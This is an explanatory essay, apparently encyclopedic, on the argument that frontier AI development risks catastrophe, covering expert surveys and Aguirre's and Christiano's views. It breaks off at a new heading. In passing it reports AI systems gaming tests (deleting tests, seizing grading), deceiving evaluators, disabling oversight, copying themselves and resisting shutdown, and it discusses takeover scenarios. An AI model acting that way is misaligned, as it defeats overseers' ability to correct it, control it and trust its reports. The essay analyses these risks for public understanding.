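# The argument that AI is on a potentially disastrous course, and why the conditions of its development matter

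## What the argument claims

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Many AI researchers, and the heads of some of those companies, argue that this work is going too fast and under the wrong conditions, and that it could end in a catastrophe from which humanity would not recover. Part of their argument is that the systems are becoming more capable while people have little control over what they do. The rest is about the conditions of development, in which a few private firms and rival states compete under little outside supervision. It matters how much of the danger comes from each, because laws, treaties and company policies can change those conditions more readily than they can solve a technical problem.

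### The terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. It includes the newest models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, but not even the strongest chess program, because that does only one task. *AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work, so that one system could both draft a contract and design an experiment. Writers differ widely on what qualifies as AGI. When the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, 22.3% said that AGI already exists and 3.9% said that nobody can ever build it, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than any person or organisation in nearly every field. For example, such a system could find more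 useful drugs in a month than the pharmaceutical industry does in a decade.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. If a programmer asks a coding assistant to make a program pass its tests and it deletes the tests instead, the assistant is misaligned in a small way. *Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down important AI systems. This can happen without a revolt. For example, a country has lost some control if its electricity grid depends on an AI system that engineers can't switch off without causing a blackout.

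A *trajectory* is the course AI development will take if its present pace, methods and incentives continue. The *context of development* is who builds AI, their incentives, the rules and oversight they work under, their security, the time they have, and their relations with rivals. A public laboratory without competitors and a start-up that must raise money soon could work on the same model in very different contexts. An *externality* is harm that one party's action causes to others. A factory that dumps waste into a river imposes an externality on the towns downstream. An AI company that takes a 1% risk of a worldwide catastrophe imposes a much larger one, because almost everyone who would die has no shares in the company.

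### The premises

Proponents differ in emphasis, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano have each set out a full version of their own. The common skeleton is this:

1. Frontier capabilities are rising quickly (mainly technology).
2. Developers cannot yet reliably make such systems do what people intend (technology).
3. Competition rewards speed (context).
4. Outside oversight is weak (context).
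5. Mistakes at this scale may be irreversible (both).
6. So continuing as now carries a serious chance of disaster (the conclusion).

Rising capability matters because people hand more work to systems that can do it. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) described businesses letting AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) contact suppliers and negotiate contracts, and researchers using AI on mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The pace of progress depends on investment as well as the technology, and investors pay more when they expect a winner.

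The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found that researchers could not explain in understandable terms how general-purpose systems reach their outputs, and had no method for giving quantified guarantees of a system's safety. One reason to expect problems with control is proxy gaming, described by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. Developers can rarely measure what they want, so they train a system on a proxy they can measure. A weak system that pursues the proxy will still mostly do what they want, but as systems become more capable, they find unforeseen ways to score well, and the gap between the score and what developers want widens.

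Competition discourages AI developers from taking precautions, and oversight can counter this. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) describe how a developer that slows down to secure its models or restrict a dangerous capability bears the whole competitive disadvantage, while most of the benefit goes to society at large. Aviation and medicine have the same gap between those who take risks and those who suffer from them, but mandatory standards, enforcement and liability close it. Saeri and colleagues judge that comparable mechanisms for AI are at an early stage or missing.

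Proponents do not trust the usual remedy of trial and error because they argue that an AI catastrophe could be irreversible. Engineers made aircraft safe by studying crashes, but this method works only if people survive a failure and can still withdraw the technology from use. Hendrycks and colleagues count as existential any catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, including extinction and permanent dystopia. Irreversibility depends partly on what a system can do and partly on how deeply institutions rely on it, so this premise is part of both halves of the argument.

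The step to the conclusion is a judgement about probability, since the premises do not make disaster certain. That probability need not be large for the conclusion to matter if everyone's life is at stake. The main point of dispute is how strongly to read premise 2. Someone who thinks developers will learn to control each generation of systems before they build the next can accept all the other premises and reject the conclusion.

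### If only the context changed

If governments ended the race and placed a competent inspector in every laboratory, but the technology stayed the same, developers would still not know how to align a superintelligent system, and a mistake could still be irreversible. But developers who lose nothing by waiting could hold off on building a system they cannot yet control. If more time and effort can solve the alignment problem, these changes would remove much of the danger. Otherwise, better institutions would help only for as long as they kept everyone from building the system.

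Much of the risk would remain even if alignment were solved. Hendrycks and colleagues divide the sources of catastrophic AI risk into deliberate misuse, races, accidents in organisations, and "rogue AIs" that their makers cannot control. They treat only the last as internal to the AI. A perfect alignment technique would produce systems that obey their owners, including owners who want a weapon or a permanent hold on power. And a firm in a hurry might not use the technique at all.

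Some people in the industry make their risk estimates conditional on how AI is developed. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of human extinction at 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Without a matching figure for a world with regulation, one cannot tell how much of the 70% he attributes to these conditions, which result from choices, including those of the companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies overstate how far this is purely a coordination problem and that each could stop on its own, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

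### Never, later, or differently

The argument's premises do not establish that nobody should ever build AGI or superintelligence, though people often interpret it that way. That conclusion also requires that no future method could make such a system safe, or that building even a safe one would be wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is perhaps the bleakest well-known version of the argument. Even its claim, as summarised in International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, is about superhuman AI that laboratories build with present methods. Read strictly, that is a case against building superhuman AI until the methods change.

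The case for developing AI later depends on something useful happening in the meantime. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. Extra time helps if researchers use it to learn how to control the systems, or if governments use it to build oversight. If the same firms resume racing with the same methods after a two-year delay, the delay only postpones the danger.

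The "under other institutions" view depends most on the premises about competition and oversight. It implies changes in who may build frontier systems, who inspects them and who pays for the damage. These changes would not necessarily slow development, though supporters usually expect them to. A single international laboratory with good inspectors and a large budget might move fast. A person can hold this view and think that AI is no more dangerous than nuclear power, whose safety also depends heavily on who runs it.

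### From Turing to the race

The worry about controlling AI is almost as old as the computer. In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing said that once machines could think, we should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1965 his former colleague I. J. Good explained how machines might surpass us: a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, which would design better ones still. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* notes Good's proviso that the machine must remain controllable enough. Good still supported building such a machine, and began his paper by declaring that human survival depended on building one early.

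Turing and Good saw the danger in the machine itself. Rivalry between its builders became a substantial part of the argument in the 2010s, when researchers at Oxford published a formal model of competing teams that cut safety to finish first (2013), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed such races in *Superintelligence* (2014). Most AI researchers were not yet persuaded even of the older, technical version of the argument. In the 2016 survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), half of the respondents thought the "intelligence explosion" argument, which descends from Good's, was unlikely or quite unlikely to be broadly correct, and 29% thought it likely or quite likely.

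By 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues treated the AI race as a source of catastrophe in its own right, because it could push actors to deploy unsafe systems even though this served nobody's interest. The version of the argument that reached newspapers in September 2026 puts the race first. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well "but they are locked in a race to get there first", according to International Business Times Australia. Coxon attributes the problem to the circumstances of a company whose staff already accept the technical warning.

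### What researchers say when asked

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at any of six conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% (2,052 people) replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake.

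The median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was much higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very large figures. Across the three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more and 26% answered 25% or more. The date by which respondents gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people also moved earlier, from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest.

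The respondents disagreed about how fast AI should be developed. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. But 72% wanted more or much more research on AI safety. Many of them therefore accept that the danger deserves work without concluding that development should slow down.

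One of several reasons not to read the 10% as a measurement is that the answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of every occupation instead of every task, the date for even odds moved from 2042 to 2098, a gap that AI Impacts cannot fully explain. Answers to the extinction questions vary less. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in 2023 three of four variants produced a median of 5% and the other produced 10%, but that five-point difference is as large as the whole rise from 2023 to 2024.

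The survey's results may also be skewed by who chose to answer. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round because he thought many of the questions took the existential threat for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If other sceptics did the same, the results overstate concern. The survey also probably under-represents staff of the frontier companies, who publish less than they used to. Some of them give figures at least as high as the survey's. In interviews released by the non-profit Palisade Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10% and Irving said about 50%. SMARTmania notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, so their figures cannot be used to correct the survey.

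An open-ended question produced yet another result. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. This is consistent with the 10% figure, since a person can believe in a one-in-ten chance of ruin and still worry more, day to day, about deepfakes. The surveys therefore cannot show that AI researchers worry mostly about extinction, but they do show that a substantial share of people who publish in the field, when asked, do not call the chance negligible. There is no record of past AI catastrophes against which to check their estimates. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reports that the team behind the 2023 round itself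 warned that such predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth".

The AI Impacts question also leaves out context, so respondents had to imagine for themselves what governments and companies would do. Saeri and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of context in a study of 272 experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and revise their own. Three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. For each of 24 risks within their own expertise, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments take no additional measures against AI risk, and once assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

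Saeri and colleagues define "competitive dynamics", one of the 24 risks, as developers or states racing for advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts gave it an average 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm if no new measures are taken. Its mean severity was 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts also judged that users and the wider public were the most exposed to nearly every risk, and that developers of general-purpose AI, together with governments and regulators, were the most responsible for dealing with it. We would expect this pattern if the danger is largely an externality.

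These figures are not directly comparable with AI Impacts' 10%, because "catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democratic norms, which is a far lower bar than extinction. Forecasting tournaments that set the bar at 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The 24 risks also overlap, so they cannot be added together. Saeri and colleagues concede that people who volunteer for such a panel may worry more than their peers, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, and two of the bank's staff sat on the panel.

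The comparison between the two scenarios is the more useful result, since the same people made both estimates. With pragmatic measures in place, the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7%. For dangerous capabilities it fell from 21.5% to 12%, and for misalignment from about 17% to 9%. So the experts expected modest policy to remove more than half of the risk from competitive dynamics and somewhat less than half of the two risks more closely tied to the technology. The difference between these reductions is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic" undefined, so each expert may have had different laws in mind.

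## Two full statements: Anthony Aguirre and Paul Christiano

Survey figures show how worried people are, but not why. Anthony Aguirre and Paul Christiano have each published their full reasoning and their recommendations for developers. Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk), argues that nobody should build AGI under present conditions. Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots, argues that developers should slow down now because otherwise they may be unable to slow down when they have to.

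### Aguirre's account of the setting

Aguirre first posted his essay, *Keep the Future Human*, in November 2023, but the current text is dated 5 March 2025. He must have written or revised its seventh chapter, *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, after the US government rescinded its executive order on AI in January 2025, because the chapter mentions the rescission. So he wrote after the race had begun in earnest but before the incidents and pauses of 2026.

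Aguirre uses "AGI" to mean a system that combines high autonomy, broad generality and expert-level intelligence, which is more specific than a system that matches skilled people. A self-driving car has autonomy without generality. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, performs at expert level but does only one thing. He counts GPT-4, a model from 2023, as general but neither autonomous nor expert. He thinks the worst dangers come from systems with all three properties, which he calls "outside the Gates".

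He says at the start that the outcome depends on the technology, the developers' choices and the world around them, and then describes that world. A handful of very large private companies are racing each other with little regulation, and many of the people involved want money or power. Relations between countries are tense, and they cooperate little. Public institutions are weak, he says, citing polls that show Americans' trust in theirs has steadily declined since 2000, though he concedes that distrust does not prove dysfunction. He thinks even the European Union's AI Act would not directly stop a company from building or releasing a dangerous system, especially in the US.

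He makes five predictions about AGI built in this setting. It will badly disrupt society, developers will lose control of some systems, a large war will become more likely, people will hand over the control they still have, and superintelligence will follow and end human rule. He expects "some combination" of these, so a reader can reject the prediction of war, for example, and still accept the others.

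### Disruption and loss of control

The disruption can happen even if every system obeys. Aguirre lists a dozen harms, including mass unemployment, a flood of convincing fakes and the end of democracy in some countries. Many of them would result from permitted, profitable uses of AI, so a model's refusal to help build a bomb would not prevent them. For each harm, he suggests asking whether highly capable, autonomous and general AI would allow it in a new way or on a new scale, whether anyone would benefit from it, and whether existing institutions would effectively prevent it. He thinks we have a big problem if the first two answers are yes and the third is no.

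The main limit on mass surveillance has been labour, since someone has to listen to the recordings and read the letters. AGI would remove that limit and could follow every citizen individually. Governments that fear their opponents would benefit, as would firms that sell what they learn about people. Whether institutions could prevent this depends on the country. Independent courts and privacy law might hold back the police in Germany, but institutions would do little in a country where the government controls the courts and does the watching. Aguirre expects governments to get such systems whatever safeguards companies build into the commercial versions.

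The test is better at finding problems than at finding catastrophes. In 1995, junk email would have gotten the same three answers: computers made it possible on a new scale, the senders profited, and no institution could stop them. Email providers then built filters, and email survived. The question about institutions covers only existing ones, not those people create in response. Aguirre replies that people could perhaps adapt to these harms, but only with much more time than they will have. This prediction therefore depends almost entirely on context, namely incentives, institutions and pace.

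The risk of losing control of the systems themselves depends much more on the technology. A company can train a more powerful AI model without learning much more about how it works, whereas engineers have to understand flight better to design a better aeroplane. Aguirre sees two obstacles to alignment. The first is that developers can train a system to act as if it cares about people, but have no way to ensure that it does. He compares such a system to an intelligent psychopath, who knows how others expect him to behave and complies when it suits him. The second is that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to gain money and influence and to avoid being shut down, much as a company that pursues only profit ends up lobbying against regulation. He notes that in tests, current models have deceived evaluators, tried to disable oversight and copied themselves elsewhere.

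Aguirre presents ChatGPT's refusal to help a user mix a poison as a mild case of software that does not do what people tell it. This example is weaker than his others because, as he acknowledges, OpenAI trained the model to refuse, so the system did what its developer intended. The two obstacles would remain without this example. Better institutions could provide more time but could not remove either obstacle.

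Aguirre's prediction that people will hand over control to AI applies even if the systems are obedient. He expects managers and generals to delegate their decisions almost entirely because of competition, since rivals who delegate to AI will act faster and better.

### Four ways a race could end

If AGI were perfectly obedient, Aguirre thinks it would still make war more likely, because whoever controlled it would threaten everyone else. He sees only four possible outcomes once companies or countries are racing to build it:

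1. The race stops, by agreement or because an outside force ends it.
2. One party builds strong AGI first and then stops the others.
3. The racers destroy one another's capacity to race.
4. Several parties keep going and reach superintelligence at about the same time.

Aguirre doubts that anyone could win the race. Whoever built AGI first would have to stop the others, who would soon have it too. In his notes, using better weapons to do this leads to war, and cyberattacks escalate to war. He dismisses the idea of an AI that persuades everyone to give up as "magical thinking". Rivals would also see the victory coming. A nuclear-armed government that expected to lose its power for good would have a strong motive to steal the system or destroy it first, perhaps by sabotaging training runs or attacking chip factories. An attempt to win could therefore end in mutual destruction. If the racers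 carry on, they leave themselves no time for the careful work needed to control AI, and they lose control to it.

He concludes that the race can end only in catastrophic conflict or in a victory for AI. This doesn't follow from his own list of outcomes, the first of which is that the race stops, and he doesn't think stopping is impossible. He notes that the US and the Soviet Union made major arms agreements after they understood that even an unanswered nuclear attack would be disastrous for the attacker. According to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving thinks that agreement among fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be enough to slow frontier AI development substantially.

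A race must either stop or continue, but the list doesn't cover every way it could continue. It need not reach superintelligence, since the technology could stall or investors could stop paying for it. A leader also need not stop the others. The US had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to end the Soviet programme. For the next four decades, the two hostile powers could destroy each other but did not fight directly. Aguirre says that several hostile parties with powerful AI under their control "looks like war again", but the Cold War suggests that a long stand-off is also possible.

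Perhaps the most realistic outcome to add to the list is that the lead keeps changing and nobody gains a decisive advantage. The economist Raghuram Rajan, writing in Mint in 2026, argues that this has happened so far. Companies regularly overtake one another and can hire one another's staff, and Chinese models have stayed only a few months behind the leading American ones. He thinks even a company with the first fully self-improving model might be ahead for only a month or two, and that nobody will dominate forever unless they disable or destroy their competitors.

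A changing lead is a separate outcome only if progress levels off. If capabilities keep rising, it just describes how several parties reach superintelligence together, which is already on Aguirre's list. A short lead could also matter more, because if AI systems packed ten years of progress into one, a two-month lead would be worth about 20 months at the old pace. Rajan's point is a stronger objection to the prediction of war, because a government has little reason to bomb a data centre if it expects to catch up within months. However, governments act on what they believe, and Aguirre notes that AGI would threaten them even if they only believed it to be decisive.

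The argument about war depends almost entirely on context. If every major power trusted one institution to build AGI, that institution's work would not invite an attack. Aguirre mentions proposals for an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics, but says that none exists or is likely to exist soon.

### Whether anyone could control a superintelligence

Aguirre's claim about superintelligence does not depend on context, because he thinks no institution could control one. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws said "do what the fern wants", the company would act so much faster and more widely than the fern that the word "control" would not apply. He uses the same analogy to argue against AI companies' plan to have each generation of AI align the next. A fern might charm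 a first-grader into looking after it, the first-grader could write instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the chief executive. Each step might seem to work, but General Motors would end up serving the fern only as far as its leaders happened to care about ferns.

Aguirre draws formal support from the law of requisite variety, which the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby set out in the 1950s. In Aguirre's rough version, a control system needs as many knobs and dials as the thing it controls has degrees of freedom. Ashby's own version concerns how far a controller can limit the range of outcomes. Suppose that *d* different disturbances can strike a system, that its controller has *r* different responses, and that, for any one response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Then each outcome can result from at most *r* disturbances, so at least *d*/*r* different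 outcomes remain possible. If a machine can go wrong in six ways and its operator has two buttons, at least three different results are possible, however well the operator chooses. To guarantee a single result, the operator would need six buttons.

The law is sound, but it does not prove Aguirre's conclusion, because it counts only the differences that affect an outcome someone cares about. One circuit breaker can stop a factory with thousands of moving parts, because most of the factory's complexity doesn't affect whether the power is on. Similarly, people who only wanted to be able to turn a superintelligence off would not need a separate response to everything it could think or do. They would be in trouble if it opposed them and found a way round the switch, but the danger would then come from a hostile goal combined with superior ability, and the law adds little to that argument.

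A controller can also get help. Ashby ended his 1956 textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, with a chapter on amplifying regulation, in which someone with a limited capacity to regulate sets up a more capable regulator to do the work. A superintelligence whose goal was to serve people would be a regulator of this kind. Whether anyone could build one is the alignment problem, which the law cannot resolve.

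Aguirre's other argument is that control requires understanding, and that anyone who could understand and predict a superintelligence would have to be superintelligent. This also proves less than it seems to. Someone who can't predict a single move of a strong chess program can still predict that it will win, and can switch it off afterwards. Aguirre writes only that the impossibility "approaches a mathematical fact". He concedes that the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics, and he hopes that a general intelligence built by totally different methods might have provable safety properties. This leaves the claim that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence built with present methods. That would be true under any institutions, but unlike a theorem, it could be changed by research.

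He also allows that AGI could go well if its builders were careful, many parties governed it by agreement, and they prevented it from developing into superintelligence. This is consistent with his claim that superintelligence is uncontrollable, since good institutions would prevent superintelligence rather than control it. But Aguirre writes that we won't get to stay at roughly human level, because developers and users compete and because AGI can improve itself. He then says that this progression is not a law of nature, and that parties who felt no pressure to race could still curtail it. Both claims can be true only if institutions can limit, perhaps for decades, a technology that gets cheaper to build every year. They would also need AGI that its developers could control, and he says nobody yet knows how to make such AGI.

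### Christiano's Hinton Lectures

Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. There he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. He later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. He now runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. From 9 to 11 November he gave that year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a series hosted by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures 2026*, 2026). He spoke for himself and not for OpenAI.

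Christiano's main claim is that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high. In the transcript that the podcast host Rob Wiblin published, Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and deciding what happens on Earth, as people do today. Anyone who tried to stop them, including the US president, would be as ineffective as a private person who tried to stop the US military. A takeover is more severe than loss of control, which can happen without one, and less severe than extinction. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but even if nobody did, he would regard a takeover as the end of human self-determination.

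He traces the conflict between people and their own programs to training, particularly the proxy gaming that Hendrycks and colleagues described. Models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get high scores, and when developers penalise the cheating, they sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A model could also secure a high score by taking control of the grading. OpenAI's agents did something close to this in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Christiano thinks the attack unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and were not aiming for a full takeover.

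He expects much more capable systems soon because companies are automating their own research. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he cited a benchmark of freelance jobs, each taking about ten hours, on which the share AI systems completed acceptably rose from under 2% to about 40% within a year. BetaKit (2026) reports his claim that the advances AI produced in mathematics during October surpassed those of the previous decade. He thinks machine-learning research could advance similarly because it resembles mathematics, though it is messier and depends more on computing power. He sees no evidence that progress will slow in the next four years.

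### What his numbers mean

Christiano's estimates are easy to confuse because they describe different events under different conditions. He gave some in the lectures and others a week later to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. Infobae repeats two more from September, taken from Gizmodo.

| Estimate | Event | Period | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% and 15% | Catastrophic loss of control | One year and three years | None reported | Infobae |
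| "Something like a coin flip" | Takeover | None given | The fastest and easiest course | Wiblin |
| "Exceptionally high" | Takeover | None given | Realistic policy responses | Wiblin |
| "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | Takeover | One year | None given | Patel |
| "Significantly more" than 10% | Takeover | One year | Full speed, without precautions that slow developers much | Patel |
| About one third | Superintelligence | One year | No slowdown | Patel |

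Christiano told his audience that he has no quantitative model that could produce such a number, and no reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases from which to calculate a frequency. He therefore calls any figure an expression of subjective opinion. His figures show what a well-informed person believes, but they are weak evidence for someone who rejects his reasoning.

Christiano's estimate of AI takeover risk in the coming year did not necessarily rise from 4% to 10% in two months. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, rounds his remark to the higher figure, but measured as a ratio, 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1%. Christiano has clearly changed his mind about the speed of AI progress. Infobae reports that over the same two months he raised his estimate of the chance of continued acceleration from 50% to about two thirds,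 while saying that the data deserve little confidence. In an interview with Patel some years earlier, he had put the chance of extremely powerful AI at only 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

His strongest claim was that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Cancer kills roughly a quarter of Canadians, so if he counts cancer as one cause, he must think the chance that AI kills a typical listener is higher than that. The chance of a takeover would have to be higher still, because many people might survive one, and he gave no model to support probabilities this high.

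Christiano gives no number for the risk under realistic policy, so, as with Marcus Williams's 70%, we can't calculate how much of the danger he attributes to the way people develop AI. He hopes the probability is "much lower" than a coin flip because developers will not take the fastest course. So he thinks the way people develop AI matters a great deal, but that the policies he expects would still leave an alarming risk.

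### Why the brakes have to come first

Christiano sees a reasonable chance that within a year or two, AI progress will look risky enough that developers want to slow it down. He worries that by then they won't be able to. Suppose a company trains a model, finds that it can't control it and delays its release. Another country could still steal the model, or the methods that produced it, from the company's servers. The delay would then no longer protect anyone, because the thief might go ahead with less care. The US would have to choose between continuing work it considered dangerous and stopping while an adversary carried on. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano considers this one of the most likely routes to an extremely bad situation.

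He thinks theft would be easy, given recent break-ins. According to Constantin, he said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. They reached the messaging service Slack or OpenAI's shared code, with enough access to extract most of the algorithmic work, and a foreign intelligence service could presumably do better.

The timing is a reason to act now. Christiano estimates that fixing security would take at least months, and possibly six to 12 months, but he also describes a scenario in which AI goes from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. In that scenario, a company that waited for a clear warning before securing its systems could run out of time. He thinks companies' risk assessment and governance are also immature, so they might miss the warning. Shutting systems down late would be hard too, because an AI that resisted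 could recruit human allies and leave the public unsure whether to blame the AI, its developer or the government.

Little of this depends on his probability estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could still want to be able to stop, just as people fit brakes to cars they don't expect to crash. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also calls the case for "building the brakes" quite strong, and says the hard questions are whether particular restraints are feasible and desirable in practice. Security, governance and the behaviour of rivals are all part of the context in which AI is developed. Even if Christiano's argument about training is entirely right, developers would be much safer if they could stop without losing what they had built.

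### What each would have developers do

Aguirre wants governments to limit the computation used to train and run AI systems. He proposes caps of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a system, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. When he wrote, no existing system had reached the training cap. He thinks governments could enforce the caps because so few companies make the hardware. One firm makes the machines that etch advanced chips, and another manufactures the vast majority of the chips. Chips could also be designed to report their location, block connections to unapproved chips, or stop working when a licence expires.

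Below the caps, Aguirre would make companies strictly liable for systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. They would have to pay for any harm even if nobody could prove fault, unless they had first shown that the system was safe. Executives could face criminal charges in the worst cases. Liability would put the cost of the externality back on the people who create it. Aguirre admits that liability is not the right tool for preventing large-scale harm, since nobody could sue after human extinction. He therefore also wants a regulator to license powerful systems before companies develop or release them.

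Christiano's immediate request is narrower. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to protect those algorithms. In the lectures he also said developers should slow down in general, which he described as "not training GPT-7".

| | Aguirre | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| What should stop now | Training above the cap, and work on AGI and superintelligence | Better training algorithms and bigger, smarter models |
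| Until when | Someone can guarantee safety and a worldwide discussion has taken place | Developers can protect their work and slow down when they need to |
| Who acts | Governments, starting with the US and then by treaty | Companies could start, with governments joining in |
| What continues | "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three dangerous properties | Work on security, alignment and safeguards |

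Although Aguirre writes "we must not build AGI", both men argue for waiting until conditions are different rather than for a permanent ban. Their proposals also support each other. Aguirre admits that his caps would weaken as algorithms improve, and cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier AI followed the same trend, a system that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need only about 10²⁵ in five years, the level at which he would only require companies to report their training runs. Christiano wants to halt algorithmic work because of theft, but a halt would also slow the weakening of Aguirre's caps. And a stolen model would be less useful to a thief whose chips would not run it.

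One objection to Aguirre's plan is that computation is a crude measure. He says it is a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. His plan also needs at least the US and China to decide for their own reasons not to build superintelligence, and he concedes that the record of preventing major powers from developing a technology they strongly want "isn't great". Aguirre also accepts that waiting would delay cures for diseases, but argues that humanity can have the benefits of AGI after someone makes it safe, whereas a failed rush could lose everything. This argument works for humanity as a whole, but patients who die in the meantime would gain little from waiting.

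Critics of Christiano mostly doubt the size or nearness of the danger. The AI researcher Gary Marcus accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but sees no credible near-term scenario in which humanity dies out, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. His objection counts more against Christiano's remark about the most likely cause of death than against the possibility of a takeover, which people might survive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who finds Christiano's case excellent overall, points out that a model that took over its own grading might collect its reward and go no further, or that people might notice in time. He also thinks people worry far too much about rivals catching up during a pause, though he agrees that a stolen model would change that. Infobae repeats another suspicion, that urgency helps some AI safety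 organisations raise money, along with Gizmodo's view that it would be cynical to stop at that explanation.

A more practical objection is that if AI systems will eventually help to solve alignment, researchers might learn more from a later pause, when those systems are better. Christiano has reason to take this seriously, since Patel reports that he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he puts his own organisation's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%. But the objection assumes a later pause will be possible, and he wants to slow down now to make sure it is.

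Christiano admits that few people share his view that work on algorithms should stop. He told Patel that a pause would be reasonably likely to happen if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, but he did not say whether anyone at either company supported one.

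## Why companies race when all share the danger: formal models

Aguirre and Christiano both expect companies to keep racing, even though a catastrophe would also kill the people who run them. This is puzzling because people are usually careful when their own lives are at stake. Several researchers have tried to explain it with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. They look for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. For example, when a whole concert audience stands up to see better, nobody gets a better view, but they all stay standing because anyone who sat down would see only other people's backs.

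### Cutting safety to finish first

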